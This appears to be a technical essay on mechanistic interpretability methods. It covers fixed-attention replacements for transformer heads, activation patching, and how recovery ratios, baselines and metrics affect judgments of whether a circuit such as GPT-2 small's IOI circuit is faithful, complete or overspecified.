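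In their copying check on the IOI name movers, Wang and colleagues assumed that a head attends fully to a name, so the check needs the head's OV circuit but not its attention pattern. In the three-position example, the check would give +3 for the correct name and −3 for the wrong one, regardless of which name received the attention weight of 0.8. A head can therefore pass the check perfectly even if its attention doesn't select the right name.

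*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes this calculation as a single matrix, W_U W_O W_V W_E, using column vectors. W_E turns tokens into vectors and W_U is the unembedding. Each column shows how much attending to one token changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

GPT-2 small's first MLP changes each token's representation considerably, so *Copy Suppression* (2023) applies it to the embeddings before computing the matrix for head 10.7, a negative name mover. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entry should be the most negative in each column. When the head attended strongly to a token in ordinary web text, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24 per cent of cases. The weights therefore predict much of what this head writes, given where it attends.

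The activation-based copying score that Olsson and colleagues use involves attention. They give a head 25 random tokens, let it attend as usual, and measure how much of its positive effect on those tokens' logits goes to the tokens it attends to. In small attention-only models, this score agrees well with a measure computed from the OV matrix alone.

OV circuits can sometimes reproduce a task vector's effect without any attention weights. A task vector makes a model carry out a task when added to its residual stream. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) multiplied such a vector by the OV circuits of all the affected heads, summed the results and injected the sum back into the model. It also added the vector itself at the final layer, to restore the part of its effect that bypasses the heads. This reproduced the effect in four models, including Llama3-8B and Yi-34B, but not in three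 others. Ablating the most important heads greatly reduced the effect in all seven, so the heads mattered even where their summed OV outputs were not enough. Those three models may also need selective attention, although the comparison does not isolate its role.

### Constant attention in BERT and its relatives

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, fixed the attention patterns of entire models. They studied two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are encoders, so each position can read from both earlier and later ones. Their method, PAPA, averages each head's attention matrix over unlabelled text and uses that average for every input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They trained a small classifier on the internal representations and compared its scores with and without the replacement.

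Averaging position by position makes sense only if each position has a similar role in every input. Hassid and colleagues therefore moved the end-of-text marker to the last position of the input, even when padding came before it. For tasks with two texts, they always put the marker that separates them in the middle of the input. IOI templates align positions by design.

Making every attention matrix constant reduced performance across six tasks by an average of 8 per cent relative to the original models. Replacing half the matrices usually reduced performance only slightly, and sometimes improved it. To choose that half, Hassid and colleagues temporarily mixed each head's real pattern with its constant one and learned how much weight to give each pattern. They then made attention constant in the heads that gave the least weight to the real pattern. Better models lost more performance when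 all their patterns became constant, which suggests that they relied more on input-dependent attention, though the comparison covers only six models.

The average drop conceals large differences between tasks. These are the scores for the smaller RoBERTa model, where a perfect score is 1:

| Task | Original | Average pattern | Own-position value | Zero output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
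| Detecting paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judging entailment | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Using only the value from each token's own position did no better than removing the heads. The average attention pattern must therefore have preserved performance by moving information between positions, even though it did so in the same way for every input.

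Some of the high scores in the table mean little. On paraphrases, the model scored 0.80 with every head's output set to zero, so 0.82 with constant patterns is weak evidence that the heads still did anything useful. Some of the altered models scored close to what always guessing the more common answer would score on this task. Finding names is more informative because removing the heads lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.57. Constant patterns brought it back to 0.89. On entailment, constant patterns restored only 0.03 of the 0.12 that the model lost.

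Hassid and colleagues also took constant matrices averaged over the entailment data and used them on the other five tasks. The scores were within 0.01 of those from the original averages. About 90 per cent of the average matrices showed attention to the token itself or its neighbours, and about 40 per cent of heads put most of their weight on marker tokens. These patterns are similar in most text, which may explain why the choice of dataset mattered so little here, when the reference set determined the result in the three-position example. An average over IOI prompts with one name order, however, also contains the location of the answer.

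Constant attention may be able to do more than these results show. Hassid and colleagues note that some other constant matrix might work better than the average. When they trained the matrices along with the classifier, starting from the averages, the grammar score rose from 0.31 to 0.34 and the entailment score from 0.69 to 0.72.

On the other hand, the classifier could adapt to the altered representations, which a logit-difference test doesn't allow. The models also lost more on predicting missing words, the task most of them had been trained for. Hassid and colleagues argue that this reflects specialisation in that task, not a greater need for attention. They cite ELECTRA, which had a different training objective. Its log perplexity on missing words worsened by 0.44, against 1 to 1.5 for the other models, though it was also much worse at the task to begin with.

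### Fixing heads during training

A model that continues training after the replacement can adapt far more than a classifier can. In September 2026 Li, Tai and colleagues tried this to make training cheaper. They trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, about the size of GPT-2 small, on 2.46 billion tokens of web text. Partway through, they recorded each head's attention on 32 sequences, chose the 36 heads whose patterns varied least, and gave those heads fixed average patterns. The value and output matrices stayed trainable.

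They stored each fixed pattern in a compact form,

P(t,s) ∝ exp(α(s) + ρ(t − s)),

where α is a preference for certain absolute positions and ρ a preference for certain distances. Using this form instead of the full average changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014 per cent. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. For these heads, two simple positional preferences were about as good as the complete average pattern.

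The cost depended on how much training remained:

| Share of training finished at replacement | Increase in final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.724% |
| 50% | 0.662% |
| 60% | 0.711% |
| 75% | 0.936% |
| 100% | 8.168% |

The results for replacement at or before 75 per cent of training show that a model can predict text nearly as well when a quarter of its heads have fixed attention patterns. Input-dependent attention in those heads is therefore dispensable, but the results do not show that the original model ignored it. The researchers measure the model at the end of training, when the fixed heads' value and output matrices may have adjusted to the new patterns and other heads and MLPs may have taken over some of the work.

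The last row is the relevant one for a circuit in a finished model, because the model had no further training in which to adapt. Fixing even the 36 least variable patterns at that point raised perplexity by about 8 per cent. When Li, Tai and colleagues made the change a quarter of the way through training, perplexity at first rose by 2.72 per cent, and the gap shrank to 0.72 per cent only with further training.

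The heads whose replacement does the least immediate harm are not necessarily the ones a model can most easily learn to do without. In one comparison, Li, Tai and colleagues chose 36 heads by how little each replacement changed the direction of the residual stream. Replacing these heads immediately raised perplexity by 4.1 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for the heads with the least variable patterns. After further training, however, the increase was 0.79 per cent for the first group and 0.67 per cent for the second.

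The same experiment shows that testing heads one at a time can understate their combined effect. Fixing a single head from the low-variance group raised perplexity by an average of 0.058 per cent. If these effects added up, fixing 36 heads would raise perplexity by about 2.1 per cent, less than half the increase from fixing them together. Interactions between heads presumably account for much of the difference. Several heads in a circuit could therefore each pass an attention-free test even if removing all their attention patterns together would impair the behaviour.

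The heads' values, still computed from the input, were useful even when their attention patterns were fixed. When Li, Tai and colleagues fixed the patterns of half the heads midway through training, perplexity rose by 2.5 per cent for the same number of training tokens. Removing the same heads entirely raised it by 3.0 per cent. Unlike the first-token head described earlier, the 36 low-variance heads gave the first token only 0.023 per cent of their attention on average and spread the rest widely over the text.

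Li, Tai and colleagues also fixed attention patterns in the already trained Qwen3-4B without retraining it. With 10 per cent of the heads fixed, accuracy on five tasks changed by between −1.13 and +0.33 percentage points, for an average loss of 0.37 points. Fixing more heads lowered accuracy further. So a trained model can have heads that need little input-dependent attention, at least as measured by accuracy on these tasks.

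### Patching the pattern or the values

Researchers can also separate a head's two halves by borrowing one of them from another prompt. Let A and x come from the prompt under test, and A′ and x′ from a second prompt. A pattern-only patch writes

Σ A′(t,s) · x(s) W_V W_O,

and a values-only patch, often called OV-only, writes

Σ A(t,s) · x′(s) W_V W_O.

Neither patch removes attention, because the pattern still comes from a particular prompt. Such patches show whether the head's attention pattern or its values carry the difference between two prompts, but they don't test whether a pattern that does not depend on either prompt would be good enough.

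The effects of the two patches need not add up. In the three-position example, take an ABBA prompt and borrow from a BABA prompt with the same two people and the same correct answer. With the borrowed pattern, the head gives 0.8 of its attention to the wrong name and writes −2.1. With the borrowed values, the names swap places under the original pattern, and the head again writes −2.1. With both, it writes 2.1, as it did originally. The total change splits into three terms:

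A′x′ − Ax = (A′ − A)x + A(x′ − x) + (A′ − A)(x′ − x).

Here they come to −4.2, −4.2 and +8.4. Each half seems to have an enormous effect, although exchanging the whole output would change nothing.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen reported results from both kinds of patch on heads in Pythia-410M. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to choose between two words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured how the logit difference between the words changed when the number of Bs went from 50 to 150. They then searched for heads that produced this change and patched them at the final position of the prompt.

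Their match score is

match = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|,

where Δ is the original change in the logit difference and Γ is the change that the patch produces. A score of 1 means that the patch reproduces the full effect, and 0 means that it does no better than leaving the head alone. Overshooting lowers the score, which can become negative.

| Order of the symbols | Heads patched | Pattern-only match | OV-only match |
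|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 10.2 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| All Cs first | 19.6, 20.2, 13.5 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | 17.3, 10.2, 15.10 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 17.3, 14.7, 19.14 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

In three of the four orders, most of the effect came from what the heads read rather than changes in where they read. When all the Cs came first, both mattered. The two scores add up to more than 1 in every row, and Li, Khargonekar and Shen warn against treating them as shares of a whole. These are also selected examples from one model, and every order except the random one had only one prompt for each count.

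The high OV-only scores suggest that a fixed attention pattern might work for some of these heads, but they don't test this directly, because during an OV-only patch the head still uses the pattern it computed for the prompt under test. That pattern may be far from uniform or from the head's average.

Changes in attention are also hard to interpret here because they can occur even when a head's pattern is constant. When all the Bs came first, head 10.2's attention to Bs rose by 0.42 relative to its attention to Cs. A head that always spread its attention evenly over the 200 symbols would also show a rise, because more of those positions now hold a B. Running head 10.2 with its average pattern over both counts would test whether it needs to adjust its attention to the prompt.

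## Calculating and reading the recovery ratio

Every replacement leaves the model with a new logit difference, which researchers usually report as a share of the original. Let D_full be the unmodified model's mean logit difference and D_rep the mean after the replacement. The raw recovery ratio is

D_rep / D_full.

The normalised ratio also subtracts a baseline, D_base, which is the logit difference after some cruder intervention:

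(D_rep − D_base) / (D_full − D_base).

The raw ratio is the special case in which the baseline is zero. Subtracting the normalised ratio from 1 gives the share lost:

(D_full − D_rep) / (D_full − D_base).

The numerator is the loss in logits, which is the same for every baseline. The baseline affects only what the loss is compared with, but that can change a score from 91 to 50 per cent.

### One head and four baselines

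Take an invented case in which a researcher tests one head of a circuit and records these mean logit differences:

| State of the model | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.5 |
| Attention-free replacement of the head | 3.4 |
| Head at its mean | 3.2 |
| Head at zero | 2.9 |
| All heads in the circuit at their means | 0.5 |

The mean replacement costs 0.3 logits and the attention-free replacement costs 0.1. Four baselines give four pairs of scores:

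| Baseline | What the score measures | Head at its mean | Attention-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference (0, the raw ratio) | Share of the model's preference that remains | 91% | 97% |
| All circuit heads at their means (0.5) | Share that remains of what the circuit's heads add by varying with the prompt | 90% | 97% |
| This head at zero (2.9) | Share of this head's effect that the replacement preserves | 50% | 83% |
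| This head at its mean (3.2) | Share of the mean replacement's loss that is avoided | 0% | 67% |

The raw ratio is the easiest to interpret, since zero means that the model has no preference between the names. But it stays high after almost any change to a single head. Even setting this head to zero leaves a logit difference of 2.9 out of 3.5, or 83 per cent. The 91 per cent therefore shows that the preference survives, but it doesn't show that the mean is a good substitute for the head.

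The baseline is the logit difference when all the circuit's heads are set to their means. Subtracting it removes any preference the model would have if none of those heads responded to the prompt. Here the baseline is only 0.5, so subtracting it barely changes the score. If it were 2.5, the same replacement would score 70 per cent.

Comparison with the zeroed head is more informative about the head itself. Zeroing the head lowers the logit difference by 0.6, and the constant part of its output recovers half of that. However, some of the 0.6 may be what Li and Janson call spoofing, where zeroing does harm of its own and so makes every other replacement look better. If another constant would leave a logit difference of 3.3, spoofing would account for at least 0.4 of the 0.6.

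The 67 per cent in the last row suggests that the value-only approximation, which applies a fixed attention pattern to the head's values, recovers two thirds of the logit difference lost when the head is replaced with its mean activation. The remaining third is 0.1 logits, which lowers the odds on the correct name by about 10 per cent. The ratio can also be negative, because the approximation can reduce the logit difference more than the mean does.

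The 91 per cent supports the claim that the behaviour hardly depends on variation in this head's output, but the 50 per cent weakens the claim that a constant reproduces what the head does. Publishing the five logit differences lets readers calculate the ratio relevant to each claim.

### Baselines for a whole circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually keep the circuit and replace everything outside it. The baseline is then the model with everything replaced. Arora, Wu and colleagues use this form of the ratio in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), with mean activations as the replacement values and the logit difference between singular and plural verbs as the metric.

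For IOI, this baseline should be close to zero. If every head writes its mean over ABC prompts, no information about the names reaches END, and the correct name has no average advantage over the repeated one. The raw and normalised ratios are then nearly equal.

The raw and normalised ratios can differ greatly when the replacement values come from prompts with the opposite answer. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and replacing everything gives −3.5, a circuit that leaves the model with no preference scores 50 per cent on the normalised ratio. A circuit that leaves a difference of 1.4 scores 40 per cent on the raw ratio but 70 per cent on the normalised one.

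Miller and colleagues found a similar shift in the floor when they measured accuracy. They tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all the model's activations with their means gave roughly 33 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0 per cent, because those activations led the model to a wrong answer.

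### Scores above 100 per cent and below zero

A raw ratio above 100 per cent means that the altered model has a larger logit difference in favour of the correct name than the original. This can happen when a replacement removes something that was reducing the difference. For example, replacing the IOI circuit's negative name movers could raise the logit difference from 3.5 to 4.2, a ratio of 120 per cent. Such a rise would be a departure from the original model's behaviour, as would a fall to 80 per cent.

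Recovery can also be exactly 100 per cent when the replacements don't match the original heads. If one replacement adds 0.7 logits to the logit difference and another subtracts 0.7, the total is unchanged, although both heads now behave differently.

A negative raw ratio means that the altered model gives the wrong name the higher logit. When Wang and colleagues reversed the S-inhibition heads' position signal, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, a raw ratio of −28 per cent. The normalised ratio is negative whenever the result is below the baseline, even if the model still favours the correct name. With the zeroed head as the baseline, for example, a replacement that left a logit difference of 2.7 would score −33 per cent, although the model would still favour the correct name by about 15 to 1.

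The baseline logit difference can also be higher than the full model's. For example, if zeroing a negative name mover raises the logit difference from 3.5 to 4.1 and using its mean raises it to 4.0, the normalised ratio is (4.0 − 4.1) / (3.5 − 4.1), or 17 per cent. The mean preserves about a sixth of the head's effect, which is to lower the logit difference.

All these scores become unstable as the denominator approaches zero. If zeroing a head lowers the logit difference by only 0.02 and replacing it with its mean lowers it by 0.03, the mean replacement scores −50 per cent, although neither change matters. A smaller denominator also magnifies measurement error. In the invented example, an error of 0.05 in D_rep changes the raw ratio by 1.4 percentage points and the ratio based on the zeroed head by 8.

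### Averaging over prompts

Researchers can average the logit differences first and then divide, or calculate a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. With two prompts, the results can already be far apart:

| | Full model | After replacement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Second prompt | 0.2 | −0.2 | −100% |
| Mean | 2.1 | 1.9 | 90% from the means, 0% from averaging the ratios |

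The ratio of means weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so the first prompt has 95 per cent of the weight and the result barely reflects that the model's answer flipped on half the prompts. The mean of ratios weights both prompts equally, but it exaggerates a small change on the second prompt, where the correct name's share of the probability given to the two names fell from 55 to 45 per cent.

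Reporting each prompt's change in logits (0 and −0.4 here) and the number of flipped answers avoids the division. A ratio of means can then summarize the results.

Researchers currently use both conventions. Arora and colleagues divide one average by another, while *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calculates a fraction for each input, averages the fractions, and reports a version weighted by magnitude as a check. Scores from the two conventions are not directly comparable, even when both are called faithfulness.

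### The IOI circuit's 87 per cent

The best-known recovery figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who used the ratio of means. They kept the 26 heads of the IOI circuit at their specified positions, replaced the output of every other head with its mean over ABC prompts, and did not ablate the MLPs. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent. These values correspond to odds of about 35:1 and 22:1 in favour of the correct name.

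When researchers replace the heads outside a circuit, high recovery supports the circuit, because the heads inside it were nearly enough on their own. But when they replace a head inside the circuit, high recovery casts doubt on that head's claimed role. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, for a raw ratio of 95 per cent, because the backup name movers took over.

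Miller and colleagues repeated the 87 per cent test on the same circuit and changed one choice at a time:

| Change | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use random draws from ABC prompts instead of means | Lower |
| Replace at every token position instead of those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Test BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
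| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Average the ratios instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

Replacing a node changes a head's output for every later component, while replacing an edge changes it for only one recipient. An edge test can therefore remove a connection that the circuit omits between two of its heads, whereas a node test leaves it in place. Since the IOI circuit specifies both connections and positions, Miller and colleagues consider an edge test at those positions the closest match to the original hypothesis. Median recovery on that test was well over 100 per cent and average recovery was close to 150 per cent, so the connections that the circuit omits presumably reduce the correct name's advantage overall.

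The drop from means to random draws was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. The effect of a larger reference set may have a similar cause. A mean over a few prompts still contains traces of the names in those prompts, which could push the model towards wrong answers much as a single draw does.

Even with the method fixed, recovery varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, and a few had recovery in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual prompts.

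Miller and colleagues also show that the type of replacement can determine which circuit is correct. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a small transformer. In one compiled model, the only useful information a certain connection carries is about token positions, and it is the same for every prompt. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the correct circuit has to include the connection. The circuit can leave it out if the replacement is resampled from another prompt, because the resampled activation carries the same positional information.

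Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, where they calculated the normalised ratio for several circuits with three kinds of replacement. The table includes circuits from three automated methods: ACDC, which removes connections one by one; EAP-IG, which estimates their importance from gradients; and Edge Pruning, which learns which ones to keep. The Docstring task is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

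| Circuit | Mean | Random draw | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, hand-built | 95.6% | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| IOI, ACDC | 116.7% | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 98.7% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 148.6% | 100.2% | 97.1% |
| Docstring, hand-built | 101.7% | 76.5% | 99.8% |

The choice of replacement changes the circuits' ranking as well as their scores. The hand-built IOI circuit is closer to the full model than the ACDC circuit is with means and optimal constants, but much further away with random draws. The Edge Pruning circuit overshoots the full model by almost half with means and matches it almost exactly with random draws. Zhang and colleagues chose the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits partly because they scored at least 85 per cent with random draws on separate prompts, which gives them an advantage in the random-draw column.

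The change of formula probably doesn't explain why the hand-built circuit's 95.6 per cent is higher than the original 87 per cent. Normalisation alone would raise a raw ratio of 87 per cent to 95.6 per cent only if the baseline model favoured the wrong name by about 7 logits, and the baseline should have almost no average preference. Differences in the prompts or in the size of the reference set are more likely explanations.

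Two other papers report starker differences. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports an IOI circuit that recovered 100 per cent in a patching test but only 69.8 per cent when the researchers zeroed everything outside it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) built and tested its circuits with activations from altered prompts. With mean activations instead, Docstring circuits in two models scored zero accuracy, while one in a third model still scored 92 per cent.

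### How much effects vary between prompts

A mean recovery of 91 per cent could come from a similar loss on every prompt or from large losses on a few. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the effect of replacing an activation in GPT-2 small varies across inputs. They replaced each connection's activation with its value on an altered prompt, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean.

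If the 0.3-logit loss in the invented case varied by the same proportion, its standard deviation would be 0.15 logits. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the mean would be 0.015 logits, so the raw ratio of 91 per cent would be accurate to within about one percentage point. The loss on a single prompt, however, could easily be anywhere from zero to 0.6 logits, so a researcher who looked at only one could conclude that the head does nothing or that it matters twice as much as it does on average.

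The variation is larger when researchers estimate effects from gradients instead of carrying out each replacement. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of such estimates often exceeded the mean. A recovery ratio needs only a few model runs per prompt, so there is little reason to estimate it from gradients, but many researchers use gradient estimates to choose the circuit.

That choice can depend heavily on the sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues used bootstrapping. For each model and task, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and reran the analysis on each. For IOI in GPT-2 small, two of the resulting circuits shared an average of 67 per cent of the connections that appeared in at least one of the two. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figure was 39 per cent.

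They recommend reporting this overlap and the spread of the circuit's error, and tentatively suggest 80 per cent overlap as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The same procedure can give a confidence interval for a recovery ratio if it computes both the numerator and the denominator from each new sample.

### The logit difference, KL divergence and accuracy

A replacement can fully recover the logit difference and still change the model's probabilities substantially. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 49 per cent, "John" 1.4 per cent and all other tokens 49.6 per cent, and a replacement lowers the logits of both names by 2. The logit difference stays the same, so the recovery ratio is 100 per cent, but the probability of "Mary" falls to about 12 per cent. The KL divergence is 0.44, several times the average from zeroing a single component of GPT-2 small on this task.

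KL divergence detects this change because it covers the whole vocabulary. It is also never negative, so a prompt on which the altered model is too confident can't cancel out one on which it is not confident enough. But it does not show whether a replacement helped or hurt the correct answer, and it also counts changes unrelated to the choice between the names. It has no natural 100 per cent either, although researchers can normalise it against a baseline, as they do in one score for how much of a head's effect an explanation captures.

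Looking at the worst prompts instead of the average can expose further problems. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used KL divergence to find the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. The IOI and Docstring circuits did not behave like the full model even on some ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

Accuracy is much less sensitive than the recovery ratio. If only the two names are compared, accuracy changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. If the logit difference fell from 3.5 to 0.5 on every prompt, recovery would be 14 per cent but accuracy would not fall. The hand-built IOI circuit is a less extreme example. With random draws it recovered 64.4 per cent of the logit difference, but Zhang and colleagues found that it chose the correct name on 91.2 per cent of the prompts that the full model got right (it reproduced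 far fewer of the model's errors).

The logit difference is the most direct of the three measures for a claim about how the model chooses between two names. Accuracy also shows whether the choice changed, and KL divergence shows whether the replacement affected the model's predictions in other ways.

### What supports the published bands?

Mechanistic Validity, an online guide to testing claims about circuits, offers cut-offs for judging whether a recovery ratio is high. This table combines the bands in its *D02 — Logit Diff Recovery* with those in its *Internal Validity* (May 2026). Both sets of bands apply to the raw ratio for a whole circuit.

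| Recovery | *Logit Diff Recovery* | *Internal Validity* |
|---|---|---|
| Above 110% | Circuit omits components that oppose the answer | Strong |
| 105–110% | No category | Strong |
| 95–105% | Circuit fully explains the logit difference | Strong |
| 90–95% | Main mechanism, with minor paths missing | Strong |
| 70–90% | Main mechanism, with minor paths missing | Moderate |
| 50–70% | No category | Weak |
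| Below 50% | Circuit misses the main pathway | Not sufficient |

These bands are conventions, and neither page cites an experiment showing that circuits scoring above 95 per cent are complete or that circuits scoring 80 per cent lack only minor paths. The guide's *measurement theory* page lists published scores as reference points, including 87 per cent for IOI and 89.5 per cent for a task about comparing years, whose score uses differences in probability instead of logits. These published scores don't show how much of a mechanism a given score represents.

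The formula also differs between pages. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency* calls 70 per cent a standard threshold and gives a normalised ratio with an altered prompt as the baseline. However, it lists the raw IOI figure as a reference point. If the altered prompt reverses the answer, a circuit can pass this threshold with a raw ratio of only 40 per cent. Mechanistic Validity's *D — How to Choose an Instrument* uses a zero-ablated baseline instead.

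In Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E4 — Effect Magnitude*, "recovery fraction" means the change after ablation divided by the full logit difference, so a high score means little of the preference survived. A component must score at least 10 per cent to count as part of the primary mechanism. The head in the invented case scores 17 per cent when zeroed and 9 per cent when replaced with its mean, so it qualifies only under zeroing.

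*Internal Validity* misreads one of its reference points, the effect of ablating the IOI name movers. Wang and colleagues report that this reduces the logit difference by 5 per cent, which is below the guide's 10 per cent cut-off for calling a component necessary. The guide lists a drop from 3.56 to 0.46, or 87 per cent, but in the original work 0.46 is the gap between the full model and the isolated circuit.

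The bands are also narrow compared with the likely error. The *measurement theory* page works through a hypothetical bootstrap in which the IOI score has a 95 per cent interval from 75 to 99 per cent, which covers parts of two bands. Elsewhere, Mechanistic Validity accepts an interval up to 10 percentage points wide as reliable. An interval of the full 10 points would fit inside the band from 95 to 105 per cent only if it were centred on exactly 100 per cent. The guide does rate reliability and calibration as the weakest parts of the measurement evidence in its IOI case study, and it advises readers to interpret every score relative to the ablation method and prompts used.

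The choice of recovery threshold can change which of two models appears to have the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the IOI circuits of a standard model and an adversarially trained one by counting how many connections each needs to reach a given recovery. The standard model needs fewer at 70 per cent, and the two tie at 80 and 85 per cent. At 90 per cent, the standard model needs 4,000 connections and the adversarially trained model needs 1,000. At 95 per cent, they need 16,000 and 2,000 respectively.

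Comparing a score with those of random components would be more informative than using a fixed band. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beats all 100. For a single head, a researcher could replace each of the model's other heads with its mean, one at a time, and see where 91 per cent falls among the results. If most heads score 99 per cent, the variation in a head that scores 91 per cent matters more than usual.

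## When high recovery means an overspecified circuit

High recovery supports the importance of the components researchers left alone and weakens the case for those they replaced. Wang and colleagues report both kinds of result for the IOI circuit. Replacing everything outside the circuit gave 87 per cent recovery, which is evidence for the circuit. Replacing the name movers gave 95 per cent, which is evidence that the model can do the task without them.

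Researchers can also replace the complement, then replace one head of the circuit as well, and see how much further the score falls. *Construct Validity* (May 2026), a page of the Mechanistic Validity guide, defines a circuit as minimal if removing any single component this way lowers the circuit's score by more than a chosen threshold. The guide suggests 2 percentage points.

| Replaced | Left intact | What high recovery supports |
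|---|---|---|
| The complement | The circuit | The circuit is nearly enough on its own |
| One head of the circuit | The rest of the model | The model can manage without that head's full computation |
| The complement and one head of the circuit | The rest of the circuit | The circuit can manage without that head's full computation |

A head can matter more once the complement is gone, because heads outside the circuit can no longer make up for its loss.

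### Overspecified, incomplete, redundant and unfaithful circuits

A circuit is overspecified if it includes components that the measured behaviour does not need, or if its description gives a component more computation than the behaviour needs. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) removed about half the connections from a GPT-2 small circuit for comparing years, and it stayed just as faithful to the model. A head can also belong in the circuit but be described as doing too much. On ABBA prompts alone, for example, a name mover that always reads the first name does as well as one that looks for the correct name.

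An incomplete circuit leaves out components that the model uses. If Wang and colleagues had left out the eight backup name movers, removing the three name movers would have ruined their circuit while hardly affecting the model. To test completeness, they look for this kind of mismatch by removing the same heads from both and comparing the results.

In a redundant circuit, some components can stand in for others. *Construct Validity* calls two heads jointly redundant if recovery stays close to the original score when either head is replaced alone but is far lower when both are replaced together. Its example is the backup name movers.

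A circuit is unfaithful if it does not reproduce the model's output. The hand-built IOI circuit recovered 64.4 per cent of the logit difference when random draws replaced everything outside the circuit, so it is fairly unfaithful by that measure.

High recovery after replacing a single head fits both overspecification and redundancy, which can occur in the same circuit. An overspecified circuit may credit the head with a computation that the model never uses for this behaviour, whereas in a redundant circuit the model may use the computation every time but have a substitute available.

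### From high recovery to an unneeded computation

The argument that a circuit is overspecified has five premises:

1. Researchers claim that a head performs a computation C and that the behaviour depends on it.
2. The replacement cannot perform C.
3. Most of the logit difference survives the replacement.
4. Nothing else in the model compensated for the loss of C.
5. The prompts and the metric would have revealed the loss of C.

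If all five premises hold, the behaviour does not need the head to perform C. The experiment shows only that the logit difference survives, so researchers have to support the other premises separately.

The claim about C has to name a computation precisely enough to be wrong, such as "this head turns the name movers' attention away from John" rather than "this head helps with the answer". *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that a head can be necessary without performing the computation that seems obvious. The paper tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that asked it to add or subtract clock times. Zeroing five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these prompts and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. For the most important head, restoring its normal activation over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage.

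If that head selected addition, patching its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add. The patch raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control activation, from a prompt with no change of operation, raised it by 1.338. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt, not a choice of operation. Labelling it an addition selector would therefore overspecify the circuit, even though the model clearly depends on the head.

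The replacement must also be unable to perform C, which depends on how researchers construct it. In their study of Pythia, Dahiya and Blondin used two mean replacements. One averaged over separate control prompts in which no name repeats. The other averaged over the tested prompts themselves, pooling all token positions within each block of sentence templates. They warn that the two measure different things. If C is signaling that a name has occurred twice, only the first replacement reliably removes it. Dahiya and Blondin also chose the head partly because replacing it had a large effect, so the size of that effect partly reflects the selection.

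A high raw ratio alone is weak evidence for the third premise, so researchers should compare it with the scores of other heads in the same layers.

Prompts built from templates can easily hide the loss of C. Suppose C is finding the second "John", which the S-inhibition heads are thought to do. The second "John" is always at the same position in a given IOI template, so the template's average attention pattern would still point to it. High recovery would show that these prompts do not require a search, but the head might still search when the position varies. A fairer test would insert phrases of different lengths before the name and average the pattern across all the resulting prompts. The metric can also hide a loss, since a circuit can match the average logit difference and still fail to reproduce many of the model's errors.

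### When the rest of the model compensates

The fourth premise often fails because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that researchers have removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, explain why this is hard to detect from the output alone. Suppose that a component normally writes x = u, and that later components add f to it, so the output is

y = x + f.

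If f = −x, later components always erase what this component writes, so the output y is zero. If f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, later components do nothing until x changes, and then they restore the lost value. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, even though the component never affected the output under erasure and produced all of it under self-repair until the researchers intervened.

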